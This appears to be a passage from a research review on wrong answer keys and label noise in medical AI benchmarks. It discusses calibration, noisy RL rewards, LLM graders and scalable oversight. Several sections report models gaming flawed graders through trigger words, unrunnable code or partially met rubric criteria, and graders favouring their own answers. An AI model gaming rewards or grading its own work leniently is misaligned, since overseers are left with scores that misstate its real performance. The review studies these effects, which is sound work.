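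Their solution is to draw several labels for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' support for each diagnosis, and set the threshold from all of them. This closed the gap in their tests, but the formal guarantee is weaker because labels drawn from the same case aren't independent. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), a target of 90% coverage guarantees only 80%. The guarantee also applies to the experts' combined opinion, so if every dermatologist overlooks a melanoma, the prediction set can omit it too.

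### What clinical studies of confidence found

Testoni and Calixto compared several confidence estimators on 1,810 exam questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten responses to the same question are spread over the options, performed best overall. Most methods that need only one response did badly. One exception was a simple regression on the length of the model's reasoning, the number of questions in it and how often the word "wait" appeared. In two reasoning models, this regression performed close to semantic entropy.

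These results measure agreement with exam keys, but the advantage of repeated responses probably doesn't depend on errors in those keys. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 responses to science and arithmetic questions, whose answers are usually easier to verify. Agreement across responses was again the best-calibrated measure, while the confidence models stated in words was biased and only weakly related to correctness.

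Other conclusions depend more on the answer key. Testoni and Calixto found that GPT-4.1 was accurate but surprisingly poor at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. On obstetrics and gynaecology questions, its accuracy was 90% and its AUROC was 0.75. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong and the errors are unrelated to confidence, its true AUROC would be about 0.85. The same errors would barely lower the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B, which got about half of these questions wrong. Comparing the two models would therefore make GPT-4.1 look worse than it is. GPT-4.1's AUROC is also imprecise because it missed only about 15 of the 145 questions.

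Like the open models, GPT-4.1 scored close to chance (31%) on the speech-pathology questions. Testoni and Calixto did not check whether the answer key for these questions was wrong. If it was, the model's confidence on them is weak evidence about its medical knowledge. The published calibration figure for this specialty, an average of the ECE and the Brier score, also looks wrong. A value of 0.016 would require high confidence on nearly all right answers and low confidence on nearly all wrong ones, which the reported AUROC of 0.50 rules out.

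Some studies write ambiguity into their cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that a model was usually underconfident, with 100% accuracy in most conditions and an average confidence of 75–85%. But on cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, its accuracy was 44% and its average confidence was 73%. This may be real overconfidence, but the 44% is four right answers out of nine, and its margin of error (roughly 14% to 79%) includes 73%. Physicians might also split on such cases, and comparing the model's answers with a single intended diagnosis can't show whether its confidence matched their opinions.

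*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests models on clinical questions with missing information or no correct option, but it also defines calibration against one labelled answer. If that answer is absent from the options, every choice counts as wrong, so substantial confidence in any option looks like overconfidence, even if some physicians would accept that option.

### Do repeated answers reflect physicians' disagreement?

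Agreement across responses works well when answers are scored against exam keys, but it is a poor estimate of how many physicians would endorse an answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option had more than 70% support.

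When twelve models answered each question ten times, eleven of them each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. The models' answers also varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians most (average correlation −0.005). A confidence estimate based on repeated answers would therefore often be 100% for a choice that nearly half the physicians would reject. The models often mentioned reasons for both options before choosing the same one again, so their repeated answers don't show that they failed to detect the conflict.

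Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AcuityBench* for a more routine decision, how urgently a patient needs care. Five emergency physicians rated each case on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. On the 217 cases that divided the physicians most, none of the twelve models tested closely matched the spread of the physicians' ratings, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. The average distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.8 to 1.0 levels, depending on the model.

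Part of that distance comes from the small samples, since five physicians and five model responses give only a rough picture of either distribution. Linzmayer and colleagues also selected the cases for disagreement among those same five physicians, so physicians on a second panel would probably agree with each other somewhat more. Comparing the two panels would show how close a model could reasonably be expected to come.

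## What do models and confidence estimators learn from bad labels?

Random label errors pull a trained confidence estimator's scores towards 50% but leave them in the right order. If the errors follow a pattern, the estimator can learn a false rule. Developers also use correctness labels to train the models that answer the questions, and there too a few consistent errors can do more harm than many random ones.

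### What random errors do to a confidence score

Some confidence estimators, such as those that count how often repeated answers agree, need no labels. Others are classifiers trained on answers labelled "right" or "wrong". One common type is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

With a standard loss and enough data, the best such a classifier can do is output the share of similar answers that carry the label "right". Suppose similar answers are right with probability q, and random errors reverse a share r of the labels. An answer then carries the label "right" if it is right and kept its label, or if it is wrong and an error reversed its label:

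learned confidence = (1 − r)q + r(1 − q) = (1 − 2r)q + r

With 5% of labels reversed, the formula gives:

| True probability | Learned confidence |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 99% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 14.0% |

The ranking of answers by confidence stays the same as long as r is below one half, so the AUROC against the true labels doesn't change. The damage is greatest for the answers with the highest confidence. An answer with a 1% risk of being wrong appears to have a 5.9% risk, and one with a 0.1% risk appears to have a 5.1% risk. If a clinic asks a doctor to check every answer with a confidence below 96%, the doctor will have to check all of them, because even an answer that is certainly right gets a confidence of only 95%.

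Random label errors also make it harder to learn from limited data which answers are more likely to be right. To distinguish answers that are right 99% of the time from those that are right 97% of the time, a developer would need about four times as many labelled answers as with clean labels.

Wrong answer keys produce less symmetrical label errors, because they mostly cause right answers to be marked wrong. If 3% of keys are wrong at random and no wrong answer matches a wrong key, an answer with probability q of being correct gets a learned confidence of 0.97q. A true 99% becomes 96%, and a true 10% becomes 9.7%.

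### When the errors follow a pattern

Suppose a developer trains an estimator on 1,000 answers, 30 of which recommend a new cancer drug. All 30 are right, but they are labelled wrong because the answer key is older than the drug. An estimator that can recognise the drug's name will learn to give almost no confidence to any answer that recommends it, and will rank those answers below the model's real mistakes, even though only 3% of the labels are wrong. Training on more questions from the same key would strengthen this false rule, and following the rule would improve the estimator's score on any test that used that key.

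The estimator can learn such a rule only if its input contains a clue. Typing errors in an answer key usually have nothing to do with the text of the question, so they act like random errors. A question with an outdated recommendation names a drug, and a question with a missing picture often contains a phrase such as "shown in the image". In MedCalc-Bench, the clue could be the name of a medical score that a faulty script computes.

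### Two copies of a model, two sets of labels

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, the audit of MedCalc-Bench, includes a controlled medical experiment on training with bad labels. The researchers used a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A model answers each training question several times, and a program rewards the answers that match the reference. GRPO then makes answers with rewards above the average for that question more likely and those below it less likely.

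Suppose the model gives eight answers, six of them right. With a correct reference, the average reward is 0.75, so each right answer scores 0.25 above the average and each wrong one 0.75 below. If the reference is wrong and matches one of the two mistakes, the average is 0.125. That mistake scores 0.875 above the average and the six right answers score 0.125 below it, so training makes the mistake more likely. If the wrong reference matches none of the eight answers, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong reference therefore does the most harm when the model already makes the same mistake occasionally.

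The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. One copy got its rewards from the original labels and the other from the labels Gemini had recomputed in the audit. Before training, the model scored 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases. The table shows two scores per model for the last three tests because the researchers ran them with two settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

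| Test | Graded by | Trained on recomputed labels | Trained on original labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases | Physicians | 51.9% | 38.4% | 13.5 |
| 887 test questions | Recomputed labels | 71.4% | 62.6% | 8.7 |
| MedQA | Exam key | 79.2%, 78.4% | 78.2%, 78.2% | 1.0, 0.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench, version 1.2 | Its own labels | 64.1%, 63.1% | 63.0%, 62.9% | 1.1, 0.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | Its own labels | 64.2%, 63.0% | 62.3%, 61.6% | 1.9, 1.4 |

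The 13.5-point gap, about seven questions out of 50, probably exaggerates the average effect because the auditors had picked the 50 cases from those where the two sets of labels differed most. The published margins of error, around 1.5 points for each score, come from averaging many tests late in training. Sampling only 50 questions would add about 14 points of uncertainty either way to each score.

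The 887-question test is larger, but its labels come from the same process as those in the better training set. If Gemini consistently misapplied a scoring rule, a model trained on its labels could learn the same error, and the test would count it as correct. The physicians' cases avoid this problem.

Part of the gap may also come from questions that have no answer. In the recomputed labels, 5.7% of the training set and 7.4% of the test set are "not available". The original labels always give a value, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for declining to answer. If that copy never declined on the test set and the other copy always declined correctly, those questions would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. Declining an impossible calculation is a real improvement, but it does not mean the model calculates scores more accurately.

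On the other medical tests, the average gain was 0.93 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5). Two of these tests are later versions of MedCalc-Bench, so only MedQA shows whether the benefit extends to a different task. The gain on MedQA was 1.0 points with one setting and 0.2 with the other.

The direction of the effect is fairly certain, because the copy trained on recomputed labels did better on the 887 questions with all nine combinations of training settings that the researchers tried. The size of the effect is less certain, and a larger model might respond differently. Training on the original labels also helped. The copy trained on them improved from 28% to 38.4% on the physicians' cases, even though most of the original labels for those cases were wrong.

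### Noisy rewards outside medicine

Most studies of faulty rewards use mathematics or code, where researchers can easily check whether an answer is correct. None of the experiments in this part is medical. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of reward errors. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

When a grader's errors are random, their effect on training depends mainly on the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.7, and the average learning signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect grader. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model keeps improving while this difference is positive, stops improving when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks, the boundary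 was also at zero.

In that theory, random errors mainly slow the training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that these errors also lower the final accuracy. Unlike that theory, their analysis includes a common penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. When errors weaken the reward and the penalty stays the same, training settles nearer to that starting point.

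Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much incorrect rewards lowered scores on short programming problems. For a random share of questions, they reversed the result for every answer. With up to 20% of questions affected, the average score was within one point of clean training, though the confidence interval at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points. With 30% affected, the average was about two points lower. In a single run on science questions, the model scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training with clean rewards, and 60.3% with 30% errors.

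An error in a medical answer key repeats in every round of training, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up. In their setup, a question with reversed rewards in one round usually had correct ones in the next.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports more harm from lasting errors. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers in mathematics with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses from training data they believed to be entirely wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those references were right.

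They also tested ordinary human errors, which are closer to the faults in medical answer keys. In a sample of 600 tasks that turn a question into a database query, they found and corrected errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original tasks gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more optimistic results. It used the model's most frequent wrong answer as the false reference, and most combinations of model and subject performed close to clean training with up to 30% of references wrong. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. Both sets of results suggest that a few percent of wrong keys, as in MedQA, would do little harm on average. The results conflict for error rates like the one in MedCalc-Bench, and neither set shows how the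 harm would be spread across medical topics.

A grader's overall error rate can be a very poor guide to its effect on training when a model can learn to trigger the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a certain word. The error rate of such a grader can be tiny at the start, when few answers contain the word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept calculating properly and added the word, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with clean training. When the word was "python", the models wrote code they could not run and followed it with an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

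A grader that rejected correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the models switched to another format. Models can't work around an error in a medical answer key this way, because they earn the reward only by giving the key's wrong answer.

### A weak grader in medical training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a learnable error of this kind in medicine. They trained a small Qwen model on 12,519 medical prompts, each with a rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in one run, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded them in another. A panel of three stronger models checked the grading but did not influence the training.

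When GPT-4o-mini graded answers from the untrained model, it wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria, as judged by a majority of the three-model panel. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. The share of these that all three panel models rejected, weighted by points, rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The 65% is so much higher than the 10% because training reinforces whatever earns points, including answers that the grader credits by mistake.

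One frequent mistake was giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires both a drug and its dose, a weak grader may accept an answer that names only the drug, and training then would not reward the model for learning the dose.

The model trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench after its score peaked at 0.293, losing a quarter of its gain, while the other model was still improving at the end, at 0.316. The panel consists of three models rather than physicians, though they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. A credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject the criterion, so the count of wrong credits is probably too low.

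### Labels for each step of reasoning

Some developers train verifiers, called process reward models, that score every step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. A final answer can be right by luck. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a chain of reasoning that contains an invented blood test result, relies on it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis of an immature teratoma, a kind of tumour.

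Their dataset covers 13,370 questions from seven medical sources, including MedQA and PubMedQA. Each question has a correct reasoning chain and a copy with errors that language models inserted, such as a changed number, a made-up finding or a missing safety check. Some sources had no written reasoning, so a model generated chains and the researchers kept those that reached the reference answer. If the reference answer was wrong, a faulty chain could enter the dataset labeled as correct.

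Eighty-six Chinese physicians reviewed the chains, usually with one physician annotating a chain and another checking it. On 1,000 chains that two physicians labelled independently, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps (kappa = 0.69). The researchers then had three language models vote on the physicians' corrections, and kept a correction only if at least two models supported it. This vote eliminated 1,600 of the 14,982 candidates.

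The vote may have removed some careless corrections. It also removed cases where the physicians were right and the models shared a mistake, which are among the most useful for training a verifier to catch models' errors. The same filter affected the test questions, so the test can't measure how much this matters. The released data include the physicians' original annotations and the models' votes, so other researchers can rebuild the labels without the filter.

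Physician review still improved the verifier. In three pairs of training runs, the version trained on reviewed labels found 76.7% of the wrong steps, compared with 70.1% for the version trained on unreviewed labels. It also raised false alarms on fewer of the correct chains (2.1%, compared with 5.6%). As with the larger MedCalc-Bench test, the test labels came from the same process as the better training labels, which may have increased the difference.

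Even the reviewed version missed many omissions, which leave no false statement to find. It detected 97.5% of steps with a changed number but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Because language models inserted the errors, the verifier may also do worse on mistakes that models make on their own.

The verifier's scores worked better for weighting votes than for choosing an answer on their own. Three models each answered MedQA and MedMCQA questions 64 times. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain majority vote. Picking the single answer with the highest score did worse than the majority vote in five of six comparisons.

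### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the error rate, the compression formula can be reversed:

q = (learned confidence − r) ÷ (1 − 2r)

With r = 0.05, a learned confidence of 94.1% becomes 99% again, but the result is sensitive to small mistakes in r. If the developer assumes 3%, the same score becomes 96.9%, and if she assumes 6%, it becomes 100.1%, which is impossible. Few medical benchmarks have error rates known this precisely, and even the estimate for MedQA depends heavily on the voting rule.

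A noise-corrected loss makes the same correction during training. It replaces each label with a corrected value, as Hanada and Futami did when they recalibrated models after training. This usually requires knowing how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both rates for existing graders from answers with known labels, then corrected the rewards. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming.

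In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the correction is much like taking larger learning steps if the grader's error rates are the same for every question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. For the grader that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the correction raises that difference from 1 to 1.43. If the method also divides by the spread of the rewards, the correction cancels out unless it is applied after that division.

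*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes another version that needs only the share of right answers that the grader rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers can estimate this share by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second grader. In medicine, physicians could check a sample of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the grader marked 59 answers wrong. If physicians found that 49% of those were right, the grader would have rejected 29 of the 970 right answers, or 3%.

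Older methods from image classification estimate how often each class is mistaken for every other class. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that open-ended answers have no fixed list of classes. Multiple-choice letters can't serve as the classes either, because B means something different in every question.

All these corrections work best when the grader errs at the same rate on every question, but wrong reference answers make the rate vary. The grader makes no errors on questions with a correct reference and rejects every right answer on the others. A correction based on the average error rate treats all these questions alike, so it strengthens false rewards along with true ones. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the exact error rate for mathematics questions with half the references wrong, and it did about as well as ordinary training. On the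 database tasks with human errors, it was 5.1–16.3% less accurate than training on corrected tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey found only one remedy for wrong references, which is to check them again, and the evidence for it comes from Zhu and Kang's study alone.

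## Can a grader or critic be tested when its expert judges disagree?

Researchers can test how well an automatic grader predicts physicians' verdicts, even when the physicians disagree. It is much harder to show that the grader judges better than the physicians, because combining several opinions into one label raises almost any grader's agreement score. Tools that criticise or debate answers are harder still to test, because researchers often try them on questions that a strong model seems to get wrong, and those questions are more likely to have wrong answer keys.

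### LLM judges compared with physicians

Most of these comparisons use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. The physicians who graded HealthBench responses disagreed on 22.5% of cases and chose "met" 77% of the time. In 1,000 cases, two of them would therefore both choose "met" about 658 times, both choose "not met" about 117 times, and disagree 225 times.

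F1 for a verdict = 2 × cases where both chose it ÷ (2 × cases where both chose it + splits)

The F1 between physicians is 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.68. Borgohain and Mariathas give a range of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1, OpenAI's grader for the benchmark in 2025, scored 0.709, so it predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would.

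Other benchmarks have since made similar comparisons. For *ClinConsensus*, two separate groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 criteria. For JHealthBench-L, pairs of physicians graded responses and a review group settled their disagreements. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQADE, in which ten physicians marked five models' answers to 3,800 questions from medical flashcards. All ten marked the answers to 200 of these questions. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared a jury of three models with clinicians on 56 outputs, using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters' scores match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

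| Benchmark | Measure | Automatic grader | Grader compared with | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | Individual physicians | 0.57–0.73 with one another |
| ClinConsensus | Macro-F1 | 0.759 (GPT-5.1), 0.826 (trained on physicians' verdicts) | Each of two groups, averaged | 0.772 between the groups |
| JHealthBench-L | Macro-F1 | 0.851 | Adjudicated labels | 0.756 with one another |
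| Med Evidence Bench | Macro-F1 | 0.930 | Majority of three | 0.904, each against the others |
| MedQADE | Kappa | 0.694 | Majority of ten | 0.612 with one another, 0.709 each against the other nine |
| MedHELM | ICC | 0.47 | Clinicians' ratings | 0.43 with one another |

A single agreement score can hide a consistent bias. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Zheng and colleagues still use GPT-5.1 as their main grader, partly because it is strict. Its strictness lowers every model's score but changes the ranking less. Four models ranked in the top five under both GPT-5.1 and the grader trained on physicians' verdicts.

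### Agreeing with a panel is easier than agreeing with a colleague

In several rows of the table, the grader agrees with the reference more often than physicians agree with one another. This can happen even if the grader is worse than every physician. Suppose each physician gives the right verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority verdict of nine physicians is right 98% of the time, so a tenth physician of the same skill agrees with it on 79% of cases (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2). A grader that is right 69% of the time would agree with the majority on 68% of cases, as often as two physicians agree with each other.

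MedQADE shows the same effect with real physicians. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612, but it rose to 0.709 when Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The second figure is the fairer comparison for a grader. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694, slightly lower but within the margin of error. The next best, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored 0.616, which would seem to match a physician by the first figure but is clearly worse by the second.

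Models and people agree more when either group's individual opinions are replaced with a combined one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which is not about medicine, measured agreement between models and people with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Alpha rose by 0.08 when the researchers replaced individual people with a majority vote of three, and by 0.07 when they replaced individual models with a vote of models. The same effect may explain why the reference labels in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which three models voted on, agreed with each of two clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other.

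In JHealthBench-L, all nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested scored above 0.756, the rate at which the two physicians reviewing each case agreed. Against the adjudicated labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. That comparison instead favors the physicians, because they helped create the labels. When they agreed, their verdict normally became the label, and when they split, the label matched exactly one of them. On average, they would therefore match the labels about 87.8% of the time (0.756 + 0.244 ÷ 2), however the review group settled the splits, and their two scores do average 0.878. A fair comparison would need a physician who had no part in creating the labels.

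Hisada and colleagues also compared English-language graders with HealthBench's individual physicians on 52 cases that overlap with their own. Without adjudication, the graders scored 0.667–0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. The graders therefore look better than physicians on one set of labels and worse on the other.

The *MedHELM* result is weak evidence that the jury matches clinicians. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are but does not check medical facts, also scored above the clinicians (0.44 versus 0.43). On one of the two datasets, ACI-Bench, the jury scored 0.31, below both the clinicians (0.46) and a simple count of overlapping words (0.45). With only 56 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the jury's overall score runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

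*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a larger jury of ten models to check whether clinical summaries contained certain facts. The jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, and a vote of ten has an advantage over one person. In MedQADE, though, voting barely helped, since the best combination of five models had almost the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

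Med Evidence Bench makes the fairest comparison that favours a grader. Zhao and colleagues compared the grader with the majority of three physicians, and each physician with the other two. A fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The grader scored 0.930 and the physicians averaged 0.904. All 1,296 verdicts concern answers from one model, so the result may not hold for other models' answers. The physicians disagreed most about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.69. Zhao and colleagues warn that the grader's higher scores on the evidence criteria don't show an advantage, because the verdicts there are ambiguous and few criteria were met.

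### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' 22.5% disagreement rate mechanically limits the score any grader can reach on HealthBench. Disagreement does impose a limit, but that limit can be well above the rate at which physicians agree with one another. A grader compared with a randomly chosen physician does best by always giving the more popular verdict.

Suppose that in every case, 87% of physicians favour the same verdict. Two physicians then disagree about 22.5% of the time, and the best possible grader agrees with a physician 87% of the time. Now suppose instead that physicians are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Two physicians still disagree 22.5% of the time, but the best possible grader agrees with a physician only 77.5% of the time, no more often than another physician would. The limit for HealthBench is somewhere between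 77.5% and 87%, but we can't tell from the data where, because almost every case was graded by only two physicians.

The trained grader in *ClinConsensus* agreed with each of two physician groups more than the groups agreed with each other. It scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, compared with 0.772 between the groups. A model trained on many physicians' verdicts can learn how a typical physician reads a criterion and ignore individual quirks. The test answers came from models not used in training, but they apparently responded to the same 250 cases, so the grader may also have learned how these physicians read particular criteria.

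A grader that perfectly predicts the typical physician's judgment will repeat any mistake that most physicians make and be marked correct for it. Showing that a grader judges better than physicians requires outside evidence, such as a biopsy result.

Split cases are of very little use for testing a grader. When two physicians split between "met" and "not met", any verdict agrees with exactly one of them, so a coin toss does as well as an excellent grader. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found in simulations that a labeller choosing at random could seem to agree better with people when more of the items were uncertain. With real data, LLM judges seemed to match the human majority largely because many labels were noisy. On items where people nearly always agreed, the people agreed with one another much more than with the models. Elangovan and colleagues' advice to report scores separately for each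 level of agreement therefore applies to graders too.

A grader can agree perfectly with physicians and still give wrong scores if the rubric is faulty. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducts 8 points for telling a user what to do while emergency services arrive. This is good advice, so a grader that correctly marks the criterion as "met" lowers the score of a good answer. They also found a criterion that deducts points but breaks off mid-sentence ("Uses heavily technical terms like.").

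### Generous and overconfident graders

Five of the nine graders in MedQADE had also written answers for it. Philipp and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than the outside graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured answers from a related model, by 4 to 12 points.

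Some of this may be general leniency rather than favouritism, since a grader that accepts too many answers from every model will also accept too many of its own. If a grader accepted its own answers 10 percentage points more often than other graders do, and unrelated models' answers 8 points more often, only 2 points would be favouritism. Favouritism can change the ranking, whereas leniency towards every model raises all the scores by a similar amount.

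The physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall, and the two that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained. The two smallest models abstained more often (4.2% and 6.4%), but their rates did not rise consistently with question difficulty.

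When a model always gives a verdict, nobody can tell which of its labels need a second look, though a strong model may have less need to abstain than a physician working outside her specialty. The physicians' votes left 374 of the 19,000 answers without a majority, and a model that never abstains labels those as firmly as the rest. The agreement scores also leave out abstentions, so a physician isn't penalized on answers she felt unable to judge, while the model is scored on those too.

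### Two clinicians and 319 hard questions

A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's answer. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less expert judge decides between them. Both are methods of "scalable oversight", which helps people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check alone. To test such a method, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and preferably why.

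In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built test sets for this purpose. One has 319 MedQA questions, chosen so that, by the answer key, a version of GPT-4 got 255 wrong and 64 right. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed the model's written explanation without seeing the key. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the key's answer.

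Recchia and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the questions were hard, the answer keys were wrong, or British and American practice differ. MedQA tests American practice. One clinician, an international resident who had passed a British specialist exam, answered all the questions. The other came from a group of nine, mostly general practitioners in the UK.

The difference in training probably explains only some of the 97. One member of the group, a surgical resident, had passed all the American licensing exams. The resident's answers matched the key 57.1% of the time, within the group's range of 50.7% to 58.8%. Each member answered only 34 to 70 questions, so this comparison could miss a moderate effect.

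The clinicians may also have deferred to GPT-4, whose answer they saw before giving their own. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model was right only about 20% of the time. The first clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The second group's agreement rates hardly changed. Recchia and colleagues did not randomly assign questions to the two conditions, so the first clinician may simply have improved with practice.

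The first clinician agreed with the model on about 201 of the 319 questions. The model matched the key on only 64, so the clinician must have sided with the model against the key on at least 137 of the other 255. For the second group, the number is at least 108. Either the model's explanations misled the clinicians very often, or many of its answers were defensible.

### Why hard questions collect wrong keys

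Recchia and colleagues left out of their results the 97 questions on which neither clinician supported the answer key. These included at least 95 of the 255 questions that GPT-4 had missed (37% or more), but at most 3% of the 64 that it got right. This gap could arise because the missed questions were harder or because the clinicians deferred to the model, but wrong answer keys would also produce it.

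Suppose 30 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, close to the rate that Google's physicians found in MedQA. A model that correctly answers 85% of the 970 questions with correct keys gets about 146 of them wrong. If it never matches a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on the other 30 questions, so 17% of its apparent mistakes have wrong keys. If it matches half of the wrong keys, as Med-Gemini may have done, the share is about 9%. At these rates, 25 to 45 of the 255 questions would have wrong keys. That would explain less than half of the 95 disputed questions, but wrong keys would be three to six times as common as in an ordinary sample.

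The problem grows as models improve. In the earlier example of a model that is 97% accurate, 29 of the 59 answers marked wrong were right. A critic that is always correct would object only to the 30 real mistakes and get credit for finding 51% of the answers marked wrong. A critic that has memorised the answer key would object to all 59 and score 100%, although 29 of its objections would be false.

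For example, MedExQA's answer key listed the ninth cranial nerve as the one that controls chewing, but the right answer is the fifth. If a model answers "the fifth", a critic that approves this is scored as having missed an error, while a critic that invents a reason to prefer the ninth gets credit. Training a critic on such labels would teach it to find fault with right answers.

Leaving out the 97 questions probably removed many of the wrong answer keys. It also removed hard questions with correct keys, where a critic might have helped most. At least one clinician agreed with the key on each of the 222 remaining questions, but the clinician and the key could both be wrong.

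Recchia and colleagues also tested whether critics could name the flaw that a clinician had described. This is a better test than asking only whether an answer is wrong, because a critic that has memorized the answer key still has to explain the mistake. But only one clinician's description counted, so a critic would get no credit for a valid objection that this clinician had missed. Another clinician who took the test identified the described flaw in 34% of 125 flawed answers, and accepted 92% of the right answers but rejected 44% of the wrong ones.

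Almost all the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did better than this clinician on both tasks. They may have been better critics, but they may also have seen MedQA's answers in training, which would have helped them tell which explanations were wrong according to the key.

### Sentences on which reviewers split

For a surgical test set, a surgical resident and a general practitioner checked 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments for and against various answers. Both accepted 1,306 sentences, both objected to 598, and they disagreed on the other 479 (20% of the total). When at least one reviewer objected to a sentence, both did 56% of the time. If they objected about equally often, their kappa was about 0.56.

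The tests leave out the 479 split sentences and use only those on which two reviewers had already agreed. On these, the majority of three clinicians matched the labels 91% of the time, but this doesn't show how well a critic handles an objection that one competent doctor would raise and another would not. The surgical resident also said that for two of the 55 questions, the best answer was not among the options, so both sides of the argument were defending an inferior choice.

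### Newer tests of debate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used difficult academic questions to test an alternative to debate. Two models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either can change its answer. Weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

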